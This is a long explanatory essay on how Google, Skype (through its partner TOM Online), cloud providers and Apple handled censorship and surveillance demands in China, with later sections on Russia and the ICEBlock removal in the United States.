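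The official was right that Google had agreed to filter its search results. But Google had also warned in 2006 that it would reconsider if conditions worsened, and in 2010 it moved the search engine to Hong Kong, where the rule did not apply, rather than defy the rule from inside mainland China.

In both statements, Google said that executives in the United States had made the decision. Drummond added in January that employees in China had not known of it, and in March that they should not be held responsible. The Yahoo case explains this precaution, even though Google kept no users' emails in China.

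The redirect lasted three months. Because Hong Kong has its own legal system, Chinese law treats it as foreign for many purposes, including censorship, according to the First Amendment Coalition. Regulators disliked local websites that linked directly to foreign ones they did not control. Google's licence was due for renewal on 30 June, and officials made clear that the company would lose it if the redirect continued, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

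Google replaced the automatic redirect with a landing page. Weintraub (2010) noted in *Google gets Chinese license* that visitors to google.cn now had to click to reach the Hong Kong site, and could use google.cn for services such as music and translation that needed no political filtering. Google announced the renewal of its license on 9 July. Xinhua reported that Beijing Guxiang Information Technology, the company operating google.cn, had promised to obey Chinese law and accept supervision. The compromise suited both sides because the licensed site no longer sent everyone to uncensored search, and Google no longer had to censor.

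### What the hacking explains, and what the censorship explains

Ending censorship on google.cn did nothing to secure Gmail. The intruders had come in through employees' computers, and the activists had probably been tricked into giving up their passwords. Adobe said publicly that it responded to the attack by investigating and improving its security. If hacking had been Google's only complaint, Google could have done the same.

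The dispute over censorship explains why Google decided to stop censoring its search results in China. Its executives had doubted the 2006 compromise almost from the beginning, as Brin's remark shows, and by 2009 officials were pressing for more censorship than google.cn had been set up to provide. Google itself cited that year's restrictions as part of its reason.

The attack explains the timing of Google's withdrawal, and probably some of the company's anger. Google had kept Gmail out of China so that police there could not demand its users' messages, and the intruders were trying to steal them. If they worked for the state, one part of the government was enforcing the law against Google while another was breaking into its systems. That would have weakened the case for treating Chinese law as a settled set of rules that let a company do business if it obeyed them.

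It is uncertain whether the intruders worked for the state. Google said the attack came from China but did not accuse the Chinese government, and Villeneuve called the attribution "unclear". Another leaked US cable reported a Chinese source's claim that the Politburo had directed the intrusion. A person cited in the cables later told the New York Times that Li Changchun had led a campaign against Google's business, but this person did not know who had ordered the hacking. The intruders may also have had targets other than activists. In 2013 the Washington Post, citing US officials, reported that they had reached a database of court orders for surveillance, which could have shown which Chinese agents the United States was watching.

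Google's share of Chinese search revenue rose from 15% in mid-2006 to more than a third by the end of 2009, according to testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2010). This does not fit well with the more cynical explanation that Google was losing to Baidu and wanted a dignified way out. But Google could afford to leave. According to ITPro, it had about 30% of a search market worth $1 billion a year, or some $300 million, while its worldwide revenue in 2009 was nearly $24 billion. A company with more of its sales or its factories in China would have found the same decision much harder.

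### Market share and later blocking

Google's search share in China fell from 35.6% at the end of 2009 to 24.2% in the second quarter of 2010, according to CIO's *Google search share falls again in China* (2010), which cites the research firm Analysys. In the fourth quarter, Google had 23.1% of search advertising revenue, slightly up on the previous quarter, according to Netimperative, and 19.6% of search traffic, according to another report of Analysys data. Baidu had more than 70% on either measure.

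Google did not censor the results it served to mainland users from Hong Kong, but the Great Firewall still filtered them. In May 2012 Google began warning mainland users when a search term was likely to break their connection, so that they could rephrase the search. It removed the warnings around the end of that year without announcing it. In June 2014, near the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, the authorities blocked almost all Google services, including search, which has stayed blocked since. That December they also blocked the remaining ways to reach Gmail through ordinary email programs.

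### Project Dragonfly

On 1 August 2018 Ryan Gallagher reported in The Intercept, an American news site, that Google was secretly building another censored search engine for China. The project, which Google called Dragonfly, had started in spring 2017. The search engine was an Android app, and Google had shown it to Chinese officials. Like google.cn, it would leave out sites that the Great Firewall blocked, show a notice that some results might be missing, and return nothing for certain searches.

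Later reports described a system that exposed its users far more than google.cn had. The prototype linked each person's searches to their phone number, which in China can normally be traced to a real name. Google would run the service in a joint venture with a local partner, whose staff could add terms to the blacklist. In a September 2018 letter to the US Senate, Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had resigned from Google in protest, wrote that the blacklist included "human rights" and the Chinese for "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", and that one interface would let the partner look up a user's searches by phone number. The app would also show only government-approved air quality figures.

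| | google.cn, 2006 | Dragonfly prototype, as reported in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the blacklist | Google's tests of the firewall | Google's tests of the firewall, with additions by the partner |
| Notice of missing results | Yes | Yes |
| Users' identity | No personal data kept in China | Searches linked to a phone number |
| Who could see search histories | Google | Google and the partner |
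| Unfiltered alternative | google.com, when reachable | None without a VPN or similar tool |

Dragonfly would have kept the notice telling users that results had been removed, but it dropped the safeguard that had separated Google from Yahoo, which was keeping user data out of China. A search history can reveal as much as an email account, and Google's Chinese partner would have had to answer police requests just as Yahoo's Beijing office did. Google could not have reviewed requests it never saw or blacklist entries the partner added without asking.

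Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended Dragonfly at a conference in October 2018 with an argument similar to the one from 2006. He said Google could answer well over 99% of queries in China, and that its mission was to serve everyone. He also called the project an experiment to see what a Chinese search engine would look like. That is a fair description of a prototype that Google never launched, and no one showed that the company had agreed to every feature in it. But the 99% estimate covers only whether a search gets an answer, not who might see the search afterwards.

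### Staff protest and the end of the project

Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from the press. The Intercept reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. In August, about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work and asking for a role in reviewing such projects. Poulson said that he was one of about five people who had resigned over Dragonfly. In November, another group of employees published an open letter under their own names demanding that Google cancel the project, and several hundred colleagues added their names. However, TechCrunch reported that hundreds of employees had signed an internal letter supporting it.

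Google's privacy staff had a more direct way to intervene. In December The Intercept reported that the Dragonfly team had been using searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The site passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, but Google stored them first. Engineers checked which websites Google would have returned for these searches, and which of those the firewall blocked. Members of the privacy team had not known about this and objected, and the engineers lost access to the data. The Intercept's sources said this effectively halted the work, because the team could no longer test the app on real searches from China.

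Managers had apparently tried to avoid this kind of scrutiny. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the project's privacy review before leaving Google, told The Intercept that the head of Google's China business had kept the privacy and security teams out of important discussions. Google disputed that it had bypassed its normal review.

In September 2018 Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, confirmed to a Senate committee that Project Dragonfly existed, but said that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. In December Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans to launch one "right now", but he would not rule it out. He also said that more than 100 people had worked on the project at one point. On 16 July 2019 Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for public policy, told a Senate subcommittee, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly."

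Google has not said why it ended the project, and staff protest was only one of several pressures. Members of Congress from both parties opposed the project, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government had approved it. The protest mattered because employees supplied much of what reporters and Congress knew, but it began more than a year into the work and depended on leaks. The privacy team's objection was probably more effective because it cut off data the engineers needed, but it too came only after colleagues found out what the project was doing.

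## Skype, cloud services and the Chinese partner company

Google never launched Dragonfly, which would have let its Chinese partner look up users' searches. Skype, an internet calling and chat service based in Luxembourg, had earlier given a Chinese company similar power over a service people were already using. From 2005, Skype offered its program in mainland China through TOM Online, a Beijing company that sold mobile internet services. TOM Online's version, TOM-Skype, secretly copied some users' messages to servers in China.

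### What the partner controls

The US-China Business Council, a trade association, noted in 2013 that foreign firms had to let Chinese partners run any internet operations based in China. The partner holds the operating licence, so it is the company that officials can threaten with closure. It usually also runs the servers and employs the people with access to them. The police therefore give their orders to the partner, and the foreign company may never see those orders.

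On paper, Skype and TOM Online's *Co-Branding Agreement* (2005) left Skype with much of the control over the Chinese program. Skype would design and produce the program at its own cost, and would own the usernames and user profiles. TOM could modify the program only as the contract allowed. The companies also agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep the joint website and its content within any Chinese laws that TOM's side identified to Skype in writing. TOM owned the majority of the joint venture and Skype owned 49%.

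TOM nevertheless built the filter that went into the program, and Skype later said that it had not known everything the filter did.

### How the program filtered and reported messages

Skype sent messages directly between users' computers, so there was no central server where a censor could read them. TOM put the filter inside the program on each user's computer instead. Knockel, Crandall and Saia, in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, took several versions of the program apart in 2011 and worked out the steps:

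1. When the program started, it loaded an encrypted list of forbidden words, then replaced it with a newer list from TOM's servers.
2. It compared text messages with the list. Earlier versions checked messages in both directions, while versions 5.0 and 5.1 checked only incoming ones.
3. If a message contained a listed word, the program did not display it. Earlier versions did not send it either.
4. The program then uploaded an encrypted report to one of eight TOM servers. In most versions, this gave the sender's username, the entire message, the date and time, and whether the message was incoming or outgoing.

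Encrypting messages in transit did not prevent this, because the program read them on the user's computer, where they had to be unencrypted. The study covered only text chat, not voice calls.

Skype disclosed the filter in April 2006 but said that it "simply discarded" forbidden messages and that there was "no compromise of people's privacy". That July, Human Rights Watch asked Skype about ContentFilter.exe, a component that TOM-Skype reportedly installed without telling users, including whether Skype's headquarters had approved it. In its reply, which Human Rights Watch (2006) published, Skype said that TOM was "obliged" to filter text and that a forbidden message was "simply not transmitted between the users", but it did not address the question about the component.

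### What Citizen Lab found in 2008

*Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008), a report for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, showed that Skype's assurances were wrong. Villeneuve ran TOM-Skype while recording his computer's network traffic, and noticed that the program sent encrypted data to a web server whenever he typed a certain English swear word. The server's folders contained logs that anyone could download, and the encryption key for most of them. He found eight such servers.

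The filter logs for August and September 2008 contained 1,045,800 messages. Many were duplicates, partly because users sent a message again when it failed to appear. Removing duplicates left 166,766 messages from 44,254 usernames. Villeneuve set aside those containing English obscenities and ran most of the rest through machine translation. About 16% of the translated messages contained the word "communist", 7% "Falun" and 2.5% "Taiwan independence". Some logged messages included passwords or bank card numbers. Other logs, going back to August 2007, recorded who had called whom.

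Many of the political messages concerned a campaign, linked to Falun Gong, that urged people to leave the Communist Party. The campaign used Skype heavily and warned its supporters about the Chinese version, TOM-Skype. But many of the people they contacted used it, so the messages ended up in TOM's logs anyway. Messages from an ordinary Skype user in any country could also be logged if the recipient used TOM-Skype. The log recorded the sender's username and the recipient's IP address.

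Villeneuve suspected that TOM was doing more than filtering. When he typed political terms from the logs into TOM-Skype, the program neither blocked nor uploaded them. Some logged messages were clearly replies to others, so the earlier messages had been delivered. Other logged messages contained only "123" or a smiley face. These would make little sense as entries on a keyword list, so TOM may have been selecting some messages by user.

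He could not confirm this, or prove that anyone used the logs for political surveillance, but they would have been useful for it. An IP address and an exact time had led investigators to Shi Tao's office in 2004, and TOM was storing the same kinds of data alongside the text of political messages.

### What Skype said it had known

Skype responded in October 2008 with a statement that Reardon (2008), in *Security breach at Skype*, attributed to its president, Josh Silverman. He said that Skype knew about the text filter but had understood that TOM did not upload or store messages, and that it was asking TOM why this had changed. TOM had fixed the security hole at Skype's urging, he said, but the companies were still discussing the message storage. *Skype's Been Hijacked in China, and Microsoft Is O.K. With It* (2013) quotes TOM's own statement, "As a Chinese company, we adhere to rules and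 regulations in China".

Silverman may well have been telling the truth, since TOM had built the filter and ran the servers. But Skype could easily have found out about the uploads, which Villeneuve discovered with a standard network tool and no help from either company. Human Rights Watch had also asked about the filtering component two years earlier. Skype had promised users privacy, apparently without checking what its partner's code did.

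Skype stayed in the partnership after learning in 2008 that TOM stored messages. At the time, it said the storage was a surprise and that it was looking into it, but less than three years later it described the storage as a legal duty. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, by Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, quotes an April 2011 prospectus in which Skype told investors that TOM's technology allowed messages to be "filtered and stored", and that it understood the joint venture was "obligated by the government to provide this filtering and storage".

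### From blocking messages to reporting them

By 2011 one version of TOM-Skype had a second keyword list that it used only for surveillance. The program displayed messages containing these terms normally but sent copies to TOM. Knockel and colleagues found 158 terms on the list, most of them about demolitions in Beijing, where developers had reportedly forced people from their homes. Five concerned the Shouwang church, a Christian congregation that was holding illegal outdoor services.

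Crandall and colleagues then collected the lists daily from April 2011 to January 2013. During 2011 TOM cut the blocking lists for its recent versions to a single term each, but it kept the surveillance lists. This probably made TOM-Skype more dangerous, because users could discuss forbidden subjects more freely without the hint of filtering that a missing message gives. The newest versions also reported the recipient's name along with the sender's.

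The study also compared TOM-Skype with Sina UC, another Chinese chat program. The two companies' lists contained 4,256 different terms, of which only 138 appeared on both. The government had probably given the companies general guidance and left them to choose the words. TOM made some odd choices, such as putting "Internet" on a surveillance list. In September 2012 it twice added terms about a territorial dispute with Japan in an outdated format that the program could not use.

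TOM could not realistically refuse to monitor its users, but it evidently had some freedom to decide how much to monitor. Skype's defence that TOM was obeying the law does not apply to those decisions.

### The change of partner in 2013

Microsoft bought Skype in October 2011 and kept TOM as its Chinese partner. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, reported in *Tom Skype is dead. Long live Microsoft surveillance* that people in China who went to skype.com landed on TOM's site instead. The site looked much like Skype's own, and visitors were not told that they were downloading a different program.

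In November 2013 Microsoft ended its partnership with TOM, which announced that Microsoft would take sole control of Skype in China. The law did not allow this, as The Register's *Microsoft announces new Skype China partner* (2013) pointed out. The new partner was Guangming Founder, a joint venture between the state-owned newspaper Guangming Daily and Founder Group, the conglomerate that had held Yahoo China's licence. A Skype manager told China Daily (2013) that the owners' backgrounds would help Skype build a good relationship with the government.

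GreatFire's tests suggested that Skype's new partner monitored users less closely than TOM had, even though a state newspaper owned half of it. The Next Web's *Research suggests Microsoft has lifted censorship restrictions for new version of Skype* (2013) reports that the group found no censored keywords, and that chats, calls and log-in details were sent encrypted to Microsoft's servers in Singapore, Ireland and the United States. Researchers at the University of New Mexico also found no added censorship or surveillance in the new version, but warned that Microsoft could still read messages.

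The main difference was who controlled the software and servers. Microsoft now signed the program's code and received the data directly, so the partner had much less to hand over. Microsoft operated without TOM's filter under much the same law, and with a partner closer to the state, which weakens the claim that the law had required everything TOM did.

Officials may have tolerated a less monitored Skype for a while. In autumn 2017 Skype disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store and from several Android stores. Apple said the Ministry of Public Security had told it that several internet calling apps broke local law. Meyer (2017), in *Skype Has Disappeared From App Stores in China*, could not establish which law Skype had broken, but suggested its encryption or the rules on real-name registration as possible reasons. If either is right, Microsoft ran a less monitored service for four years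 and then lost its main way of reaching new users.

The change may not have protected existing users either. GreatFire asked Microsoft what would happen to the messages TOM had stored and whether Microsoft would tell the people affected, but had received no reply when it published. TOM's servers were still supplying keyword lists for some old versions of the program in July 2014.

### Yahoo, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud

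Other foreign companies have handed over more of their operations to Chinese partners than Skype did. The table shows which company would have to respond to a police request for a user's data.

| Service | Operator in mainland China | Who answers a police request |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo China, from October 2005 | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| TOM-Skype, 2005–2013 | TOM Online | TOM Online, for the messages and call records it stored |
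| Microsoft Azure | 21Vianet | 21Vianet |
| Amazon Web Services | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia | Sinnet or NWCD |

Alibaba took over Yahoo China along with the right to use the Yahoo name. After that, as Callahan told Congress, Yahoo would not even learn of police requests. (Alibaba's Qwen models have since given it a part in Apple's plans for AI on iPhones in China.)

Azure and Amazon Web Services are cloud services, which rent computing power and storage to other organisations. According to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for business customers, 21Vianet runs the Chinese version of Azure on technology licensed from Microsoft. The Chinese system is physically separate from the global one. Customers sign their contracts with 21Vianet, and Microsoft has no access to the data they store there. Customers must also register public websites with the local police within 30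 days of launch, and 21Vianet can suspend access to sites that miss the deadline.

Amazon has a similar arrangement with two companies, Sinnet and NWCD (Ningxia Western Cloud Data). In 2017 Sinnet told customers to stop using unapproved VPNs on its servers, and Amazon said Sinnet was responsible for making sure customers followed local law.

This shows only that the police would approach the Chinese partner, and that Microsoft or Amazon might have no say in how it responds. It is not evidence that 21Vianet, Sinnet or NWCD monitors its customers as TOM did.

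### The foreign name and the local decision

GreatFire's *China listening in on Skype* noted that people often trust a foreign service more with their privacy. Skype had a particularly good reputation among Chinese democracy activists, who thought it was harder to monitor than the telephone. TOM-Skype benefited from that reputation because it carried Skype's name and logo, but decisions about users' messages were made by TOM, whose licence, staff and servers were all in China. Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing at least reported to California, so an American executive could in principle have stepped in. TOM had no superior abroad, and Skype could say it had not known what TOM was doing.

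Companies that use partners can reasonably reply that for most of this period they could not get a licence without one, so the alternative was to stay out or serve China from abroad. A partner can also protect the rest of the business. 21Vianet has no access to data in Microsoft's global cloud, so the police cannot get that data by ordering 21Vianet to hand it over. The foreign company also avoids Yahoo's problem of having to ask its own employees to choose between a user's safety and their own, although the partner's employees may still face that choice.

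This reply is convincing for Azure, because the two systems are separate and the customers are organisations that have signed a contract with 21Vianet. Apple later made a similar arrangement for iCloud with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, but there the customers were ordinary iPhone owners. The reply is weak for TOM-Skype. The law required Skype to have a partner, but there is no sign that it required a website that hid the difference between the two programs. Because both programs used the same network, the partnership exposed Skype's other users instead of protecting them. Someone in Toronto who wrote to a friend in Shanghai had no contract with TOM and little reason to suspect that TOM might be keeping the message.

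## Apple's removal of VPN apps from its Chinese store

Apple had already removed many VPN apps from its Chinese app store by the time Skype disappeared from it in autumn 2017. Officials gave their orders about the store directly to Apple, not to a Chinese partner. Apple has since continued to remove apps for governments, usually with the explanation Jerry Yang gave in 2005, that it has to follow local law.

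### Why one store matters so much

An iPhone owner in mainland China can normally install apps only from Apple's App Store. Android owners can install apps from different companies' stores or directly from a developer, as Axios' *Apple CEO hopeful Chinese VPN restrictions will be eased over time* noted. Officials therefore need only one order to Apple to keep an app off iPhones, but they have to deal with many stores and websites to keep it off Android phones.

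When Apple removes an app from the store, existing users keep it but get no updates and cannot move it to a new phone (Tsai, 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*). This is a particular problem for VPNs, which need updates as the Great Firewall gets better at recognising them. Some services can offer a website instead, but a VPN that has to carry all of a phone's traffic cannot run as a web page.

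Apple determines which country's store a person sees by their account, not their location. GreatFire pointed out that someone with a Chinese account and bank card therefore cannot install a VPN app even after travelling to the United States. The removal thus affects users outside China, though only to a limited extent, since a determined user can open a second account registered in another country.

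### The removals of July 2017

Fortune (2017) reported that on 29 July 2017 Apple began notifying developers that it had removed their VPN apps from its Chinese store for breaking Chinese law. MacDailyNews' *U.S. Senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy blast Apple CEO Tim Cook* (2017) says the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had asked Apple to remove them. On 1 August, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told analysts that China required VPN operators to hold a government licence and had begun enforcing this more strictly that year. According to 9to5Mac, he added that the store still had hundreds of VPN apps, including hundreds from developers outside China.

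The government was unlikely to license a VPN for opening sites that it blocked, so for that use the licensing rule came close to a ban.

In October, Senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy wrote to Cook asking for an explanation. They reminded him that, when accepting a free expression award that year, he had spoken about enabling people around the world to speak up. Apple replied that it had removed 674 VPN apps from the Chinese store in 2017. GreatFire's *About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China* welcomed this as the first time Apple had been open about its censorship in China, but asked whether officials had named all 674 apps and whether there had been one order or several. David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had already asked Apple in August whether it had tried to limit the removals or told customers about them.

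GreatFire's first question is the most important. If the ministry supplied a list of apps, Apple carried out an order, but if it only told Apple to remove unlicensed VPNs, Apple's staff decided which apps those were, much as Google's staff had decided which sites to leave out of google.cn.

### Cook's defence

"We would obviously rather not remove the apps," Cook said, but "we follow the law wherever we do business". He also answered critics who had contrasted the removals with Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. According to Fortune, he said US law had supported Apple in that dispute, but Chinese law did not support it in this one.

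Cook's account answers the charge of inconsistency, but it implies that customers in China could expect less from Apple, because it was American law that let the company defend users in the FBI case. GreatFire concluded that the freedom of speech Apple supports is "the exact legal minimum imposed on it by laws around the world".

Cook also argued that Apple could do more good by staying. He hoped the restrictions would loosen over time, because innovation needs the freedom to communicate. At a conference in China that December, he said companies should take part because "nothing ever changes from the sideline". Apple had told the senators that it disagreed with the ban on VPNs and had "questioned the legal basis of the request", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Leahy agreed that Apple was a force for good in China but thought it had a moral obligation to push back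 harder.

Apple also had strong commercial reasons to stay. Google earned little of its revenue in China when it stopped censoring search, while Apple sold nearly $70 billion of goods there in 2023, about a fifth of its revenue, and had most of its smartphones assembled there, according to CJR's *Apple's censorship in China is just the tip of the iceberg* (2024). These reasons do not make Cook's argument insincere. If Apple had left, its customers would probably have bought phones from companies under the same rules. Cook said he understood that other app stores had to meet the same VPN requirements.

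The restrictions have not loosened as he hoped. Over the next nine years, the authorities ordered Apple to remove more kinds of app, including messaging apps that it had been allowed to offer in 2017. Apple's private objections may still have prevented something worse, but the company has not published any example that would let outsiders judge.

GreatFire also argued that Apple's rule would be disastrous if everyone adopted it. Tools for getting round the firewall depend on web hosts, content delivery networks and domain registrars, and none would work if all of these companies obeyed Chinese censorship orders. The argument is partly unfair to Apple, because its rule covers only the countries where it does business. A hosting company in California with no Chinese operations could follow the same rule and still serve a VPN. But as more companies enter the Chinese market, fewer are left in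 that position.

### From news apps to a messenger that needs no internet

Before it removed VPN apps from its Chinese store, Apple removed both the English and Chinese versions of the New York Times app in December 2016. emptywheel's *Did NYT’s Mandarin Translations Cause Trouble for Apple?* quotes the full statement from Apple's spokesman, who said Apple had learned the app was "in violation of local regulations" but did not say which ones. Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that other foreign news apps were unaffected, and that the removal came on the day a New York Times reporter contacted Apple about a potentially embarrassing story. The timing may be a coincidence, but Apple's explanation was too vague to rule out other motives.

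The table compares this with later removals.

| Date | App | Who asked | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The New York Times | Chinese authorities | Unspecified local regulations |
| July 2017 | VPN apps | Industry ministry | No government licence |
| October 2019 | HKmap.live | Reportedly Beijing, after criticism in state media | Danger to police and residents |
| April 2024 | WhatsApp and Threads | Cyberspace Administration | National security |
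| November 2025 | Blued and Finka | Cyberspace Administration | None beyond the order |
| Announced April 2026 | Bitchat | Cyberspace Administration | Breach of the rule on security assessments |

HKmap.live let people in Hong Kong report where police and protesters were during the 2019 demonstrations. Apple removed the app, saying people had used it in ways that "endanger law enforcement and residents in Hong Kong". Tsai notes that users could still add the service's website to their home screens, so the removal did not end access. In the same month, Apple also removed the app of Quartz, an American news outlet that had covered the protests.

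Fortune (2024), citing consultants who track the store, reported that the 2024 order covered WhatsApp and Threads and that Apple also removed Signal and Telegram. The firewall already blocked these services, so people in China needed a VPN to use them. The apps had still been downloaded more than 170 million times there since 2017, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by CJR. The reason for the order is disputed. An anonymous source told the Journal that officials objected to posts about President Xi Jinping, which Apple denied. Others saw the order as retaliation for the bill against TikTok then before the US Congress. Apple said it had to follow the law "even when we disagree", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Apple removes WhatsApp, Threads from App Store in China on government orders* (2024).

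Blued and Finka were two of China's largest gay dating apps. AP reported, in a story carried by Newsday, that an "express" version of Blued was still in the store after Apple removed the main one.

Bitchat, developed by the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, passes encrypted messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. It needs no internet connection, account or central server, so the Great Firewall has no traffic to filter. MacTech's *Apple removes Bitchat from its Chinese App Store* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration cited a rule requiring a security assessment of services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Apple also withdrew Bitchat from TestFlight, its channel for trial versions, according to CoinGeek's *China orders Apple to take down Jack Dorsey Bitchat*. Officials have few ways to control an app that doesn't use the internet, and restricting its installation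 is one of them.

Developers can find it hard to learn what they did wrong. The makers of Plague Inc., a game about a pandemic, learned in February 2020 that the Cyberspace Administration had found illegal content in the game, but not what that content was. When the developers of the podcast app Pocket Casts asked Apple why it had removed the app, Apple referred them to the Cyberspace Administration.

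### What Apple's counts include

Apple first published figures for government removal requests in July 2019. Governments had asked it to remove 634 apps in the second half of 2018, including 626 requested by China, according to MacRumors (2019). Apple said most of the Chinese requests concerned pornography, gambling and other illegal content.

Heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report* notes that Apple removed 1,307 apps at China's demand in 2024, of which 1,131 were games without the required licence and 176 were other apps. In 2025 China's total was only 196, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. A drop in the number of unlicensed games could account for most of this decrease, so it may not reflect a steep fall in censorship.

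A count of apps is also a poor measure of what users lose, because WhatsApp and an obscure gambling app each add one to the total. Apple does not name either app in its summary. More importantly, the figures cover only removals that followed a government demand.

### Removal before anyone asks

In May 2021 the New York Times reported that Apple had its own system for keeping forbidden material out of the Chinese store. An internal team rejected or removed apps that it thought might break Chinese rules, using special software and reviewers trained to spot forbidden topics, according to AppleInsider's *Report details security compromises Apple has made to placate China*. The newspaper found that tens of thousands of apps had disappeared from the store over several years, including foreign news outlets, gay dating services and encrypted messengers. (The investigation also covered Apple's transfer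 of iCloud data to Guizhou.)

Apple said the report relied on "incomplete, outdated and inaccurate information", according to Axios' *Apple faces dilemma over Chinese censorship and surveillance* (2021). Apple added that it might not agree with the laws behind its decisions but had to follow them. This is a defense of screening for illegal content in general, and it leaves open how far Apple's screening went.

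The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple Is Censoring its App Store for China* examined 3,257 apps that were available in other countries in 2020 but missing from the Chinese store. It classed 964 as politically sensitive. About a third of these were VPNs and similar tools, and others concerned Tibetan Buddhism, Hong Kong or gay life. Pornography and gambling apps made up less than 5% of all the missing apps, although Apple had said they were the main targets of Chinese requests.

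The study cannot show that Apple removed any particular app, because some developers choose not to offer their apps in China. Netflix, for example, had no licence to show its programmes there. The data came from GreatFire's website, which tests only apps its visitors search for, so politically sensitive apps were probably overrepresented. The Times report is stronger evidence of what Apple did because it described the process inside the company, while the study gives a better idea of which subjects were affected.

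Screening apps in advance is defensible. Apple checks every app before it goes on sale in any country, and in 2025 it rejected about 2.1 million of 9.1 million submissions worldwide, mostly for reasons such as poor performance. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires app stores to act when they know that a developer is distributing forbidden information, even if no official has complained. Apple would take a risk by approving apps it expected officials to reject. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple now has a page where developers of generative AI apps for China can submit their regulatory filings. Checking for a required document involves little guesswork.

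A company that screens apps by topic is likely to remove more than the law requires while telling the public that it only obeys the law. GreatFire argued in an open letter to Apple that Chinese law forbids calling for Tibet's independence but does not forbid mentioning Tibet. A reviewer trained to look for the topic is likely to reject apps that do either. Nobody has issued an order that the developer could challenge or that Apple could count in its transparency report. Google practised the same kind of self-censorship on google.cn, but it at least told users when results were missing.

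### Russia

Apple removed seven apps at Russia's demand in 2022 and 12 in 2023. The number rose to 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, more than half of that year's worldwide total of 2,045, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). Vietnam came second with 335 and China third.

Apple does not name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were VPNs. That is likely, because demand for VPNs had surged as Russia blocked YouTube, WhatsApp, Telegram and other services. Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, also sent Google 801 demands in 2025 to remove tools for getting round the blocks.

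The removals resumed in 2026 after an apparent pause. The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026) ("Apple has resumed its VPN purge at Roskomnadzor's demand") reported that Apple took down Incy, an app for connecting to VPN servers, in October. People had adopted Incy as an alternative to Happ, which had already disappeared from the store.

Local law is only part of the law that a multinational company obeys. In June 2026 Apple removed the apps of VK, Russia's largest social media company, without warning, and the Kremlin's spokesman called this "strange, to say the least", according to Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026). VK protested that it had never been under sanctions, which suggests that Apple was concerned about sanctions. If so, Apple was following another country's law at the expense of its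 Russian users and against the wishes of their government.

### ICEBlock in the United States

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to Michigan Public (2025), it alerted users within five miles of a sighting, did not carry photos or videos, and deleted each report after four hours. The app had more than a million users, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

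On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it that day, along with similar apps, citing information from law enforcement about "safety risks". The previous month a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple gave the same explanation in September 2026 and said its concerns included those the administration had raised.

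The safety concern deserves some weight, and Apple had a precedent. Tsai points out that it already banned apps that warn drivers about drink-driving checkpoints, though he did not think those apps were illegal either. But ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, denied that it encouraged violence, and Michigan Public reported that an analysis of federal court records did not support the administration's claim that attacks on agents had spiked.

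Another app from the same group of removals fits the safety explanation less well. Eyes Up archived videos of ICE activity, so it was more useful for documenting what agents had done than for finding them. Apple had reviewed and approved it but changed its mind as soon as officials made contact, according to a court ruling described in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The judge found that the officials had demanded removal rather than requested it, and had probably violated the First Amendment. *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the government settled the case in November 2026 and agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta to remove such material. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Aaron's separate lawsuit over ICEBlock, *Aaron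 v. Bondi*, as ongoing.

ICEBlock does not appear in Apple's count of government removals. For 2025 Apple reported 39 such removals in the United States, and according to a footnote, all were apps from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, removed under an act of Congress. The Attorney General had publicly said she demanded ICEBlock's removal, but Apple evidently did not class this as a government takedown demand. AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* reports that Apple told the developers they had broken its own guideline against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content.

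### An even rule or a convenient tool

Much of Apple's record fits the rule of obeying local law in each country. Apple gave the same explanation for removing VPNs, WhatsApp and Blued, and it followed an American statute against ByteDance just as it followed the Chinese licensing rule. It says that it removes an app only in the country whose government demanded the removal, which is better than letting one government decide for the whole world. A company that obeyed only democratic governments would have to decide which governments to obey, and Apple might well decide based on its sales.

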